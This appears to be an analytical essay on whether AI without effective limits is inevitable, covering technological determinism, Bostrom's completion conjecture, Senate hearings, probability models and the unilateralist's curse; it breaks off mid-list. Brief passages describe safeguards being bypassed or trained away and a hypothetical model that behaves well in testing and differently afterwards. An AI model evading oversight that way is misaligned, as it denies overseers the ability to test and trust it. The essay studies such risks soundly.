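# Is Unconstrained AI Inevitable? The Argument, the Spread of Capabilities, and the Effect of Opposition and Tampering

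## What the claim says

The inevitability claim is that somebody will eventually build artificial intelligence (AI) without effective limits, whatever any one company or government decides. People often put it as "if we do not build it, someone else will". *Human Level AI Is Not Inevitable*, an essay from *The Guardian*, describes this reasoning as common inside AI companies, where people usually add that whoever built it instead would be less responsible. The essay also quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible".

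Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that industry witnesses and senators often treated AI as unavoidable. The idea that technology is inevitable is older than AI, and scholars call it technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines its strong form as the view that technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. People have applied it to the printing press and the car, although Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* points out that the car's dominance only seems inevitable in hindsight.

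Unconstrained AI is an AI system that someone builds or runs without effective limits on what it does or what people may use it for. In the claim "unconstrained AI is inevitable", both "unconstrained" and "inevitable" have several meanings, and much of the disagreement arises because people switch between these meanings.

### The argument in five steps

The slogan leaves most of its reasoning unspoken. Written out, it runs as follows:

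1. Unconstrained AI is possible.
2. The ability to build it spreads to more and more actors.
3. Some of those able to build it will want to.
4. Nothing will stop all of them for ever.
5. So, given enough time, someone builds it.

The argument gets its force from the asymmetry between preventing unconstrained AI, which has to succeed against every actor, every year, and building it, which has to succeed only once. The spread of the ability therefore matters even though a single builder would be enough, because each new capable actor is one more that somebody has to dissuade or stop. Some defenders also rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide if research does not effectively cease. However, the conjecture is about having a capability, not running it without limits.

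The conclusion follows only if "them" in the fourth step means the actors who are both able and willing. Suppose governments stopped every willing actor and left alone only those with no interest in the project. On a looser reading of "them", the first four steps would then be true and the fifth false.

### Models, weights and the layers of control

How easily the ability spreads depends on what it takes to build an AI system. Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The processing power needed to train and run a model is called compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report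 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with contributions from over 100 experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so models lose the label as better ones appear. Most frontier developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the product of expensive training, but they are stored in a file that can be copied cheaply. Even if a website takes the file down, the developer cannot recall the copies people have already saved.

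Safety controls are measures that limit an AI system. They are layered so that if one fails, another may still work. Engineers call this approach defence in depth.

- Trained refusals come from further training, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to decline harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. The refusals are part of the weights.
- Filters and monitoring are separate software around the model. Filters check what users put in and what the model puts out. Monitoring looks for signs of misuse, and the developer can then close the account.
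- Security of the weights keeps the file away from thieves, whether outsiders or employees. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they cite research which suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.
- Law is the layer that the developer does not choose. Early in 2026 most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn company practices into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act is one such law; BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the survey of the same name, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers.

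None of the technical layers is dependable alone. An update to the same survey, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), reported that sophisticated attackers got past a model's safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. All four layers can apply only while the developer keeps the weights private. Once the developer publishes them, they can no longer be guarded, and a user who runs the model at home can leave out the filters and the monitoring. The refusals and the law remain, but the user can train away the refusals, and the authorities have to find the user before they can enforce the law.

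### Three meanings of "unconstrained"

"Unconstrained" may describe development, meaning that nobody outside the company limits how capable a model may become. The company can still tightly control the finished product. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody outside the companies had limited how capable these models could become, but the companies released them with more safeguards than before.

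"Unconstrained" may also describe running a model without safety controls. For example, a hobbyist might download an open-weight model and retrain it until it refuses nothing. That model may be well behind the frontier, though Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. The hobbyist still has full control of it and can stop it by switching off the computer.

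In the most alarming sense, an unconstrained system is one that nobody can control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This can happen without the other two conditions. For example, a company under strict laws, with refusals, filters and monitoring all in place, could lose control of a model because it behaved well in testing and differently afterwards. This example is hypothetical, but it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

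The five steps look quite different depending on which sense a speaker means. If the subject is a model without safety controls, the conclusion is already true of models below the frontier, and the open question is whether it will become true of much more capable ones. If the subject is a system beyond anyone's control, the first step is itself in dispute, because nobody has shown that such a system is possible. The third step is also odd in this sense, because few people want a machine they cannot control. Such a system would more likely arise by accident, as a by-product of somebody's pursuit of profit or military advantage, so we can infer little about its likelihood from what people want.

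### What "inevitable" can mean

A strictly inevitable event happens whatever people do. A conditionally inevitable event happens eventually unless people act to prevent it. For example, a house with a leaking roof will fall down unless someone mends it. Both kinds of inevitability differ from a forecast, which gives the chance of an event within a stated period, such as "more likely than not by 2040".

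Strict inevitability entails conditional inevitability, but not the reverse. Neither entails a forecast, because "eventually" could mean five years or five thousand. Even a confident forecast doesn't entail either kind of inevitability, since a forecaster may give an event a ninety per cent chance of happening within twenty years because they expect people to do nothing about it. Amy drew a similar distinction in *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, a newcomer's post on the forum LessWrong. She was convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks) was coming, but not that it was inevitable, and she asked whether people could simply decide not to build it.

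Versions of the five-step argument differ only in the fourth step. If that step says "Nothing *can* stop all of them", the argument claims strict inevitability. If it says "Nothing will stop them unless people organise to do so", the argument claims conditional inevitability, which is far easier to defend. "Nobody will in fact stop them" is a prediction about politics.

Speakers also differ in how sure they are. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, sort writers who expect AI to transform society into a strong camp, who think it certain, and a weak camp, who think it probable. They place Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the strong camp. Vinge asserted in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was coming and that the technical route to it could not yet be predicted and was not important. Kurzweil extends the growth curve of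 computer chips into a law of accelerating returns that covers the history of the universe. Bostrom is their example of the weak camp. In 2009 he made the outcome depend on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible, and he thought both conditions likely but not guaranteed. Someone can think AGI only probable and still believe that nobody could prevent it if it were feasible. *Is “AI” Inevitable?* (2026) suggests reading the word charitably, as "very likely" on current information, and for much casual talk that is probably right. But a very likely outcome might still be prevented, and people who use the word "inevitable" in policy debates often mean to rule that out.

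### Evidence for one claim, offered for another

William Dally, a senior vice president of the chip maker Nvidia, told a Senate hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send the software around the world at the press of a button. In Leach's reading, industry witnesses used such statements to argue that limiting the spread of AI is neither possible nor desirable. The facts Dally cited are good evidence that nobody can recall what developers have already published, but poor evidence about future frontier models. Those models need tens of thousands of chips like the ones Nvidia sells, and chips can't be sent electronically.

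When some experts called for a pause in AI development, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, answered, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcement. His forecast was reasonable, but using it as a reason not to legislate would be circular, because senators like him partly determined whether the industry would have law enforcement.

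The most common substitution involves time. *On Inevitability* (2026), a blog post, observes that the word "inevitable" covers the entire future, so a plausible claim about the next million years can pass for a reason to build superintelligent AI today. It proposes calling an event "n-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within n years. It then argues that superintelligence is not inevitable on any short horizon, because advancing the frontier costs hundreds of billions of dollars and only a couple of companies can do it. That count of companies is narrow, and the short lag of open-weight models behind the frontier is evidence against it. Even so, a few decisions could delay an event that depends on a few very large and visible investments.

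A similar objection applies to talk of a race between companies or countries. As AI Impacts notes, the fact that many people are racing does not show that racing is their best strategy.

Belief in the claim can also help make it true. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and hurried to be first. This supports the forecast but counts against strict inevitability, the idea that AGI will arrive whatever people do, because the outcome depends on what competitors believe. The same tension appears in a 2024 essay by Altman that *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines. He presents AI as the natural end of thousands of years of discovery, starting from melted sand, but he also writes that the path ahead is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", the last of which people can withhold.

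### Why opponents of AI appear twice

The fourth step assumes that nothing will stop the builders, and that assumption becomes less safe as opposition to AI grows. Opponents might slow development by voting, campaigning, suing, or pressing for laws and treaties. They also have allies who are not against AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers, signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months.

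A few opponents of AI might attack its safety controls, hoping that a public disaster would turn people against the technology. Tampering means deliberately altering, disabling or removing those controls without authority. It differs from sabotage, which is deliberate damage to models, data, buildings or projects, whether or not safety controls are involved. Sabotage may reduce the amount of AI in the world for a while, but tampering could create an AI system with no effective limits, even if the person responsible wanted no AI at all. The third step considers only the danger from people who want to build such a system, so it doesn't cover opponents who tamper.

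## Whether everything that can be built gets built

"If we do not build it, someone else will" is a special case of the belief that people eventually build everything they can. Writers usually credit the physicist Dennis Gabor with the shortest version, that what can be made will be made. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a longer one in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954). He used the word "technique" for all efficient methods, from machines to office procedures, and thought technique had become autonomous, so that people adapted to it and no longer directed it.

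In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a more careful version of Gabor's unconditional maxim, adding a condition and explaining what would make his version false.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with the laws of physics and with material constraints, so the conjecture covers machines that nobody yet knows how to make.

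Bostrom does not define an "important basic capability", but the phrase narrows the claim. Several different devices can provide the same capability. Undersea cables, radio and satellites can all carry a message across an ocean in seconds, and the conjecture would hold if people had invented only one of them. The words "important" and "basic" also exclude minor abilities. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, drops both words and extends the claim to every capability that the laws of physics allow, which brings it much closer to Gabor's maxim.

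In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid recall that futurists of the 1950s predicted a small nuclear power plant in every house. If such plants were feasible, their absence is evidence against Gabor's claim but not against Bostrom's, because households got their electricity another way.

Bostrom makes this conjecture because he thinks short-term choices about research affect when people obtain a capability, but not whether they do. If funders neglect a technology, someone may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks by the early 2000s, but chips designed for video games later made training so much cheaper that a small university group could show how well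 the networks worked. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour determines where the first piles form, but the sand fills the whole box if they keep pouring.

He names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible capability might be so difficult that it stays out of reach however long people work on it. Or a capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues.

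Bostrom argues that a technology requiring many steps takes longer to build but can still be built if each step is feasible. He thinks a system would be too hard to build if it were so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. He asks doubters whether they think a technology will never come, or only that it won't come within 50, 200 or 10,000 years.

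Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. If it kept halving on that schedule forever and the amount of research stayed constant, all future progress would add up to about 19 years' worth at today's pace (13 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). Research would never cease, yet most of what can be built would never be built. The decline probably doesn't follow a fixed schedule, though. If productivity falls because researchers find the easiest ideas first, it will fall more slowly as discoveries become rarer, and progress can continue without limit at an ever slower pace. The conjecture could then still hold, but "eventually" may be a very long time.

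The possibility that people never develop a feasible technology matters more for AI, because it depends on what they decide. The comparison with sand obscures this, since sand slides into empty corners by itself, while somebody has to choose to develop a technology even when it takes very little effort. Researchers mostly work on what somebody pays them to work on, and they could avoid an area for as long as funders and governments want them to.

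### From having a capability to using it

Bostrom himself adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. He says the outcome depends on the order in which technologies arrive, laws and customs, the choices of individuals and institutions, and chance. For example, several states have had nuclear weapons for decades, but none has used one in war since 1945.

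The conjecture therefore supports only the conclusion that advanced AI will one day be possible for someone, provided that it is physically possible and counts as an important basic capability, and that research does not effectively cease. The conclusion that someone will run it without constraints also requires that someone is willing to do so, that nobody stops them, and that they can get round whatever safety controls exist by then. The conjecture is about what research can achieve, so it does not support any of these claims about motives, politics and security.

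The conjecture also applies to safety. Reliable control of advanced AI, if possible, is surely an important basic capability, and so is the ability to detect a secret training project. By Bostrom's reasoning, humanity will obtain both. But the conjecture does not specify the order in which capabilities are developed, and a method of control is of little use if it is developed after the system it is needed for.

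### Joy's case for giving technologies up

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies, and even the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. His Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* dealt with genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, which he feared because their products might copy themselves. He considered and rejected two other responses. He thought escaping into space would leave most people behind, and the problems might follow those who left. In his view, defensive shields would be about as dangerous as the threats. One proposed shield, a kind of immune system made of tiny machines, might attack the living world it was meant to protect.

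Joy took the American decision to abandon biological weapons as his model. He explains that these weapons take an enormous effort to create, but hostile states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so a country that develops them endangers itself. The same reasoning applies to an AI model whose weights are expensive to produce and cheap to copy. It gives the leading developer a selfish reason to hold back, which the slogan about "someone else" leaves out. However, that reason is much weaker if a rival is about to produce the same thing.

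Joy acknowledged that relinquishment would be hard. Verification, he argued, gets harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. Nuclear weapons were comparatively simple to verify because their military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and other countries could measure the radioactivity from tests. Companies would pursue the new technologies for profit, so inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He also conceded that ideas, unlike uranium, do not have to be mined and can be copied by anyone.

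His critics disagreed with him for different reasons. Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. Kurzweil, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), argued that the technology was inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Oversight would be pointless if nobody could constrain the technology, so even Kurzweil did not treat *unconstrained* technology as inevitable.

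Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, had a more practical objection, which the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* reproduces in part. People cannot say even with hindsight whether cars have been good on balance, he wrote, so they can hardly judge in advance which technologies to forgo. His argument is that people would choose badly, which leaves open whether they could refrain. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, thought that Joy had overstated the threats and understated the solutions. In their view, society tempers the course of a technology as the two develop together, and people who look only at the technology see one possible course and think it unavoidable. This counts against Kurzweil's confidence as much as Joy's alarm, though it doesn't guarantee that society will react in time.

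Bostrom raises the hardest problems for relinquishment when he asks whether humanity might decide to stop developing technology at some level and stay there. Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue, and the decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement for tens of thousands of years or more. Whatever made it last, such as mind control or global surveillance, would also have to change human life less deeply than the technologies that people had given up.

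These problems are formidable for a permanent, worldwide halt to technological development, but smaller if governments want to prevent one kind of AI system for fifty years. The objection about surveillance is also about the harm it does, since a surveillance state might prevent AI and still be a terrible place to live. Bostrom accepts later in the same paper that a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance could preserve the status quo.

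### Necessity and choice

According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), most scholars who study technology think that societies shape it, while politicians and computer scientists present AI as a force that acts on society from outside.

The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980, in a passage that Leach quotes, that people have by far the most choice when a technology is new, before equipment, investment and habit fix the early choices. One of his examples was a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers had developed. It suited large farms, because it was expensive to buy and cheap to run, and the tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing farm workers sued the university for spending tax money on it, many people dismissed the critics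 as enemies of progress. But the public university's decision to develop the machine was not inevitable.

Historians call it path dependence when where a technology ends up depends on earlier choices, including ones that people could easily have made differently. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found it in the history of nuclear missile guidance. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he argued that missiles became more accurate because particular organisations wanted accuracy and paid for it, and that greater accuracy was not simply the natural next step. *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, distinguishes hard determinism, in which technology itself drives change, from soft determinism, which leaves room for economic, political and cultural causes.

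Determinists can answer that people have often invented the same thing independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. This is good evidence that few inventions depend on one person, but weaker evidence that inventions don't depend on anyone's choices, because independent inventors have usually worked in similar societies, on similar problems, with similar tools.

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims at "the full automation of the economy", hold a very strong version of the view that whatever can be built gets built. They compare the course of invention to a "tech tree", the chart in a strategy game that shows which technologies unlock which others. They argue that humanity discovers this tree rather than making it, so people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. In *Technocalvinism*, a rebuttal for the Cosmos Institute,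 the entrepreneur Luke Drago calls this belief closer to faith than to law. He argues that people have steered technology before, and he would like to see AI's equivalent of renewable energy. Kulveit objects that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together, since a well-coordinated civilisation could choose its own way through the tree. He sees a trend in that direction, but that doesn't mean humanity can do this yet.

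In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller defends a milder determinism, in which much of a society's character follows from how it produces what it needs. Keller gives the example of rice, which depends on irrigation. Keller may well be right, but this claim is about how a technology affects a society that has it. The inevitability argument depends on the claim that a society must acquire a given technology, and Keller's view gives no reason to believe that.

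Bostrom claims less than Mechanize does. He allows that a second run of history might have had no Industrial Revolution, or a very different one, but holds that the path doesn't affect which important capabilities people end up with. Winner's and MacKenzie's cases are therefore strong evidence against Mechanize but weak evidence against Bostrom. For AI safety, though, the path may matter as much as the capabilities people end up with. Publishing the weights of a powerful model, for example, is the kind of early choice that Winner described, and nobody can reverse it later.

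### The trouble with "eventually"

Critics can also object that no evidence could refute a claim about what happens "given enough time". If humanity has not obtained some capability by the year 3000, a defender can answer "not yet". If research has stopped by then, Bostrom's condition no longer holds, so the conjecture predicts nothing. Because "important basic capability" is vague, a defender can also call a missing capability unimportant, or say that people obtained it in another form, as they did with electricity at home.

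The best reply is that a claim can be well founded without a deadline. Physicists rightly say that a uranium atom will eventually decay, although no date would prove them wrong, because they understand the process and have measured its rate. Bostrom makes a related point that a traveller's location may be hard to predict one hour into her journey but easy to predict after five, when she will have arrived. His argument also rests on a process that historians could examine, in which general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop. But a fair examination would have to count the technologies that nobody ever took up, and those leave few records.

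This reply makes the conjecture a reasonable expectation about the very long run, but not a forecast.

### What the forecasts assume

Fisher and Severini examined the assumptions behind dated forecasts about AI. They compared prominent writers who expect AI to transform society with those who don't, and concluded that the two camps disagree mainly about history and philosophy, and less about the technology. They divide both camps into weak and strong forms. Weak sceptics, such as the forecaster Theodore Modis, are willing to make long-range predictions but expect growth to level off in an S-shaped curve. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead.

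Every position in the debate depends on three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognise it, how much history is a sound basis for predictions, and whether innovation will speed up, keep a steady pace or stall as obstacles multiply. Expecting AGI soon requires favourable answers to all three, and calling AGI certain also requires being sure of those answers.

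Such extrapolation has a poor record, whether it predicts endless growth or a plateau. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams predicted from the growth of coal output that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to early figures for internet use and expected use to level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of experts to put human-level machine intelligence at around mid-century. Fisher and Severini object that only 31 per cent of those asked responded to one of the surveys, and that most respondents came from conferences the pollsters themselves ran. *On Inevitability* adds that people can extend the same trends to mutually exclusive futures, such as superintelligent machines or human minds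 running on computers, which cannot all be inevitable.

Bostrom's completion conjecture assumes much less than these forecasts. It requires that machine intelligence be possible and that research continue, but not that progress follow any particular growth curve. Someone can reject Kurzweil's curve and still accept the conjecture, but they would have to give up predicting when machine intelligence will arrive.

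### What senators thought possible

Beliefs about inevitability matter in politics because they affect which policies people consider. Leach's study of the Senate hearings on AI is the closest look at this. She grouped statements from about 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses into themes. Three ideas recurred: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is unstoppable, and American companies that build it are serving American values.

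The second idea narrowed the options. Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that institutions have time to adapt, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach points out that he left out the option of not building it. Blumenthal also left it out when he said a pause was not going to happen. Leach also noticed that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable, yet so fragile that strict rules would stall it. Read charitably, they meant that AI will advance somewhere in the world whatever the Senate does, but that America could lose its lead. But that is an argument about which country builds it first, and it doesn't show that limits are futile.

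Leach has weaker evidence for her interpretation that the senators were echoing the industry. She did not compare senators' views before and after the testimony. In the first hearing, Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", two hearings before Dally of Nvidia used the same image, so he can't have got it from Dally. Her figures also vary, since the paper elsewhere counts only sixteen participants, ten of them from industry. The senators were also still open to rules, and one of the hearings was titled *Legislating on Artificial Intelligence*. They dismissed a narrower option, slowing or limiting the development of AI itself.

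Technology and Society finds the same pattern in a video that Senator Bernie Sanders published in October 2025. Sanders warned that AI could destroy perhaps 100 million American jobs in ten years and insisted that people could still act. His main proposals were a 32-hour working week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care. These would help people live with AI but would do little to change what companies build.

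### Whether the belief makes itself true

Fisher and Severini's suggestion that belief in AGI could bring it about depends on competition. Vinge argued in 1993 that superintelligence offered so great an advantage that people would do anything to be first. A company that accepts this will think holding back changes only who wins, so it invests more. Its rivals take this as a sign that the technology is coming and invest more too.

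According to *On Inevitability*, the belief leads national-security officials to conclude that they are in a race with China. It also leads AI safety researchers to try to make superintelligence go well, and many never consider trying to prevent it. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* says that venture capitalists and the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, like to hear deterministic claims in a sales pitch. People who sound certain therefore have a better chance of getting the money to make their predictions come true. MacKenzie came to a similar conclusion about missiles, that trends in technology persist partly because engineers and their funders expect them to.

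The atomic bomb is the best-known case. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might soon be possible and mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Technology and Society notes that Germany never mounted a sustained effort, so the Americans had little competition. Joy's *Wired* essay adds that the project continued after Germany's defeat, probably because of its momentum. It is hard to know how much the fear of a German bomb mattered. The bomb was feasible, and another country might well have built it later even if Einstein had never signed, so the fear may have had more effect on when it was built and by whom than on whether it was built.

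Believing that a technology is inevitable can also lead people to try to prevent it. Joy asked people to stop developing dangerous technologies because he was convinced they were close. A warning can lead to a treaty or a race, depending largely on whether the people who hear it think they can act together. A single company that stops believing in inevitability achieves little if its rivals still believe in it, and each company would want to know that the others had changed their minds before it slowed down.

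## What "given enough time" implies

If a company slows down on its own, its rivals can continue, and the more rivals it has, the more likely it seems that one of them will. A short probability formula makes this intuition exact.

Suppose that n actors could each build unconstrained AI, that each does so with probability p, and that their decisions are unrelated. The chance that any one of them holds back is 1 − p. The chance that all of them hold back is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one acts is

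1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5 per cent, the chance that at least one actor builds unconstrained AI is about 40 per cent with 10 actors and over 99 per cent with 100, even though each actor will probably hold back. The 5 per cent figure and the other inputs to the worked cases below are illustrations. Nobody has measured how likely a given company or government is to build unconstrained AI.

### Actors who are not independent

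Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the actors are independent, meaning that knowing what one does would not help us predict what the others will do. AI developers are not independent. They read the same research, so a convincing demonstration of danger could deter many of them at once. They also buy chips from the same few suppliers, and many are subject to the same laws.

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the laws fail everywhere. If they fail, each actor has a 50 per cent chance of building unconstrained AI, and if they hold, nobody builds it. Each actor's overall chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of a hundred actors builds it is about 10 per cent, rather than the 99 per cent it would be if their choices were independent. Adding more actors cannot raise it above 10 per cent.

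Dependence between actors can also make the event more likely. "If we do not build it, someone else will" implies that developers replace each other. If one company drops out, its engineers, investors and customers move to the next. In the extreme case, at most one of them ever builds the system and their separate chances add up, so ten actors with a 5 per cent chance each give a total of 50 per cent, instead of about 40 per cent if their chances were independent. We can therefore learn little from the number of capable actors unless we also know how their chances are related.

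### Adding up the years

The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If H is the sum of the hazard rates over a period, the chance that the event happens during that period is

1 − exp(−H)

where exp(−H) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −H. This is the earlier formula applied to time, because the event fails to happen only if it fails to happen in every year.

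The chance approaches certainty only if H grows without limit. Four cases show how much depends on this:

| Hazard rate | After 50 years | After 100 years | Over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, constant | 39% | 63% | certain |
| 1% a year, halving every 20 years | 21% | 24% | 25% |
| 1% a year, falling to a half after 20 years, a third after 40, a quarter after 60, and so on | 22% | 30% | certain |
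| 0.1% a year, doubling every decade | 36% | over 99% | certain |

When the hazard halves every 20 years, the yearly risk never reaches zero, but the event probably never happens, because the later years together add very little risk. If the hazard fell more slowly, the chance of it ever happening would be higher, at 51 per cent if the hazard halved every 50 years and 76 per cent if it halved every 100 years.

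In the third case the hazard also falls forever, but too slowly for its sum over time to stay finite. The event is therefore certain to happen eventually, though its probability reaches 90 per cent only after about two million years. For the first 50 years this case is almost indistinguishable from the one above it, so we could not tell from a few decades of experience which case we were in.

The last case starts with the lowest risk and reaches even odds after about 56 years. It most closely matches the fear that each year more actors can build a dangerous AI system. The doubling can't continue forever, but it only has to last about half a century for the risk to reach even odds.

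### Sotos's model of a spreading technology

If n independent actors each have a small chance of acting in any year, the hazard rate is roughly n times that chance, so it doubles when the number of capable actors doubles. Sotos, a physician, used this relationship in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long civilisations last. He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of other technological civilisations, and he suspected biotechnology because people who learn to cure genetic diseases also learn how to cause them.

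His model has two inputs. E is the number of entities (people, groups or states) that control a means of ending civilisation. P is the chance per year that each entity uses it, out of hatred or stupidity or by accident. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), which gives a median lifespan of about 0.7/(E × P) years.

Sotos puts E at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, who control nuclear weapons. A median of 1,000 years would then require P to be no more than 0.035 per cent. If a million people had the means, and each had a one in a billion chance of using them in a given year, the median would be about 700 years. To see how large E could become, he counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found more than 1.5 million, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. If all 180,000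 people could end civilisation and P were one in ten million, his formula would give a median of just under 40 years.

Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms today, and nobody knows P, so these figures are not forecasts. They do show how sensitive the lifespan is to the spread of the technology. A median of 600 years falls to about 190 if E grows by 1 per cent a year. How fast AI capabilities spread therefore matters a great deal, even if each new actor is very unlikely to misuse them.

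Sotos's model also assumes that the first use always ends civilisation. It builds on a 2013 model by J. Cooper, in which an attack kills about half the population on average and the survivors can recover. Cooper found a mean of 8,000 years before extinction. The first unconstrained AI might also do limited harm and frighten governments into stricter controls, so the probability that someone will build one is separate from the probability that it will destroy us.

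Sotos argues that defences may not catch up, because there may be a long series of possible attacks, each needing its own defence. If there were a million and each took a year to counter, civilisation would be exposed for a million years. People would also have to manufacture each defence, distribute it and decide to use it in time. He admits that this is speculative. The argument is plausible for viruses, but less clearly so for AI, where the developers with the most capable models could use them for defence before others catch up.

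Sotos calls his lifespans a best case for any given average P because differences between entities shorten them. A single person who acquires the technology in order to end civilisation has a P of 1, however harmless everyone else is. This is right about differences between people, but uncertainty about the overall hazard rate has the opposite effect. If the rate is equally likely to be 2 per cent a year for ever or zero for ever, the average is 1 per cent. The chance that the event happens within a century is then 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the rate were known to be 1 per cent, and it never rises above 50 per cent. Anyone who is unsure whether the risk will persist should be less confident that the event will eventually happen than the average rate suggests.

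### The unilateralist's curse

An actor does not have to be malicious to do something harmful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how a group of people who all want the common good can still do too many harmful things.

In their model, N agents each consider an initiative whose true value, V, they don't know. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, and the agent goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If V is negative, the initiative is harmful, and p is the chance that an agent's error is big enough to make the estimate positive anyway. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is again 1 − (1 − p)^N.

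Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. A single agent then makes the mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes it is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten. As the group grows, the *average* estimate gets more accurate, but the *highest* estimate determines the outcome, and it tends to rise further above the true value. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else at the auction thought the item was worth less.

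One historical example in the paper on the curse is Thomas Austin, who in 1859 imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for a touch of home and some hunting. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a powerful model is in a similar position. Most developers may think it too dangerous, but it will happen if even one is optimistic enough to do it.

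Better evidence would help more than the formula first suggests. If research halved the typical error, reaching even odds would take about 30 agents instead of four. Shared evidence also weakens the curse by making the errors less independent, but if that evidence is misleading, everyone may make the same mistake.

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to become less willing to act alone. They suggest three ways to follow it:

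- Agents can share their data and reasoning before they decide. This is often slow, and sometimes the information is itself the danger.
- Agents can demand a higher estimate before they act, because they know that if they alone want to go ahead, they are probably the most over-optimistic. In one worked example, where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations for two agents and 1 for four.
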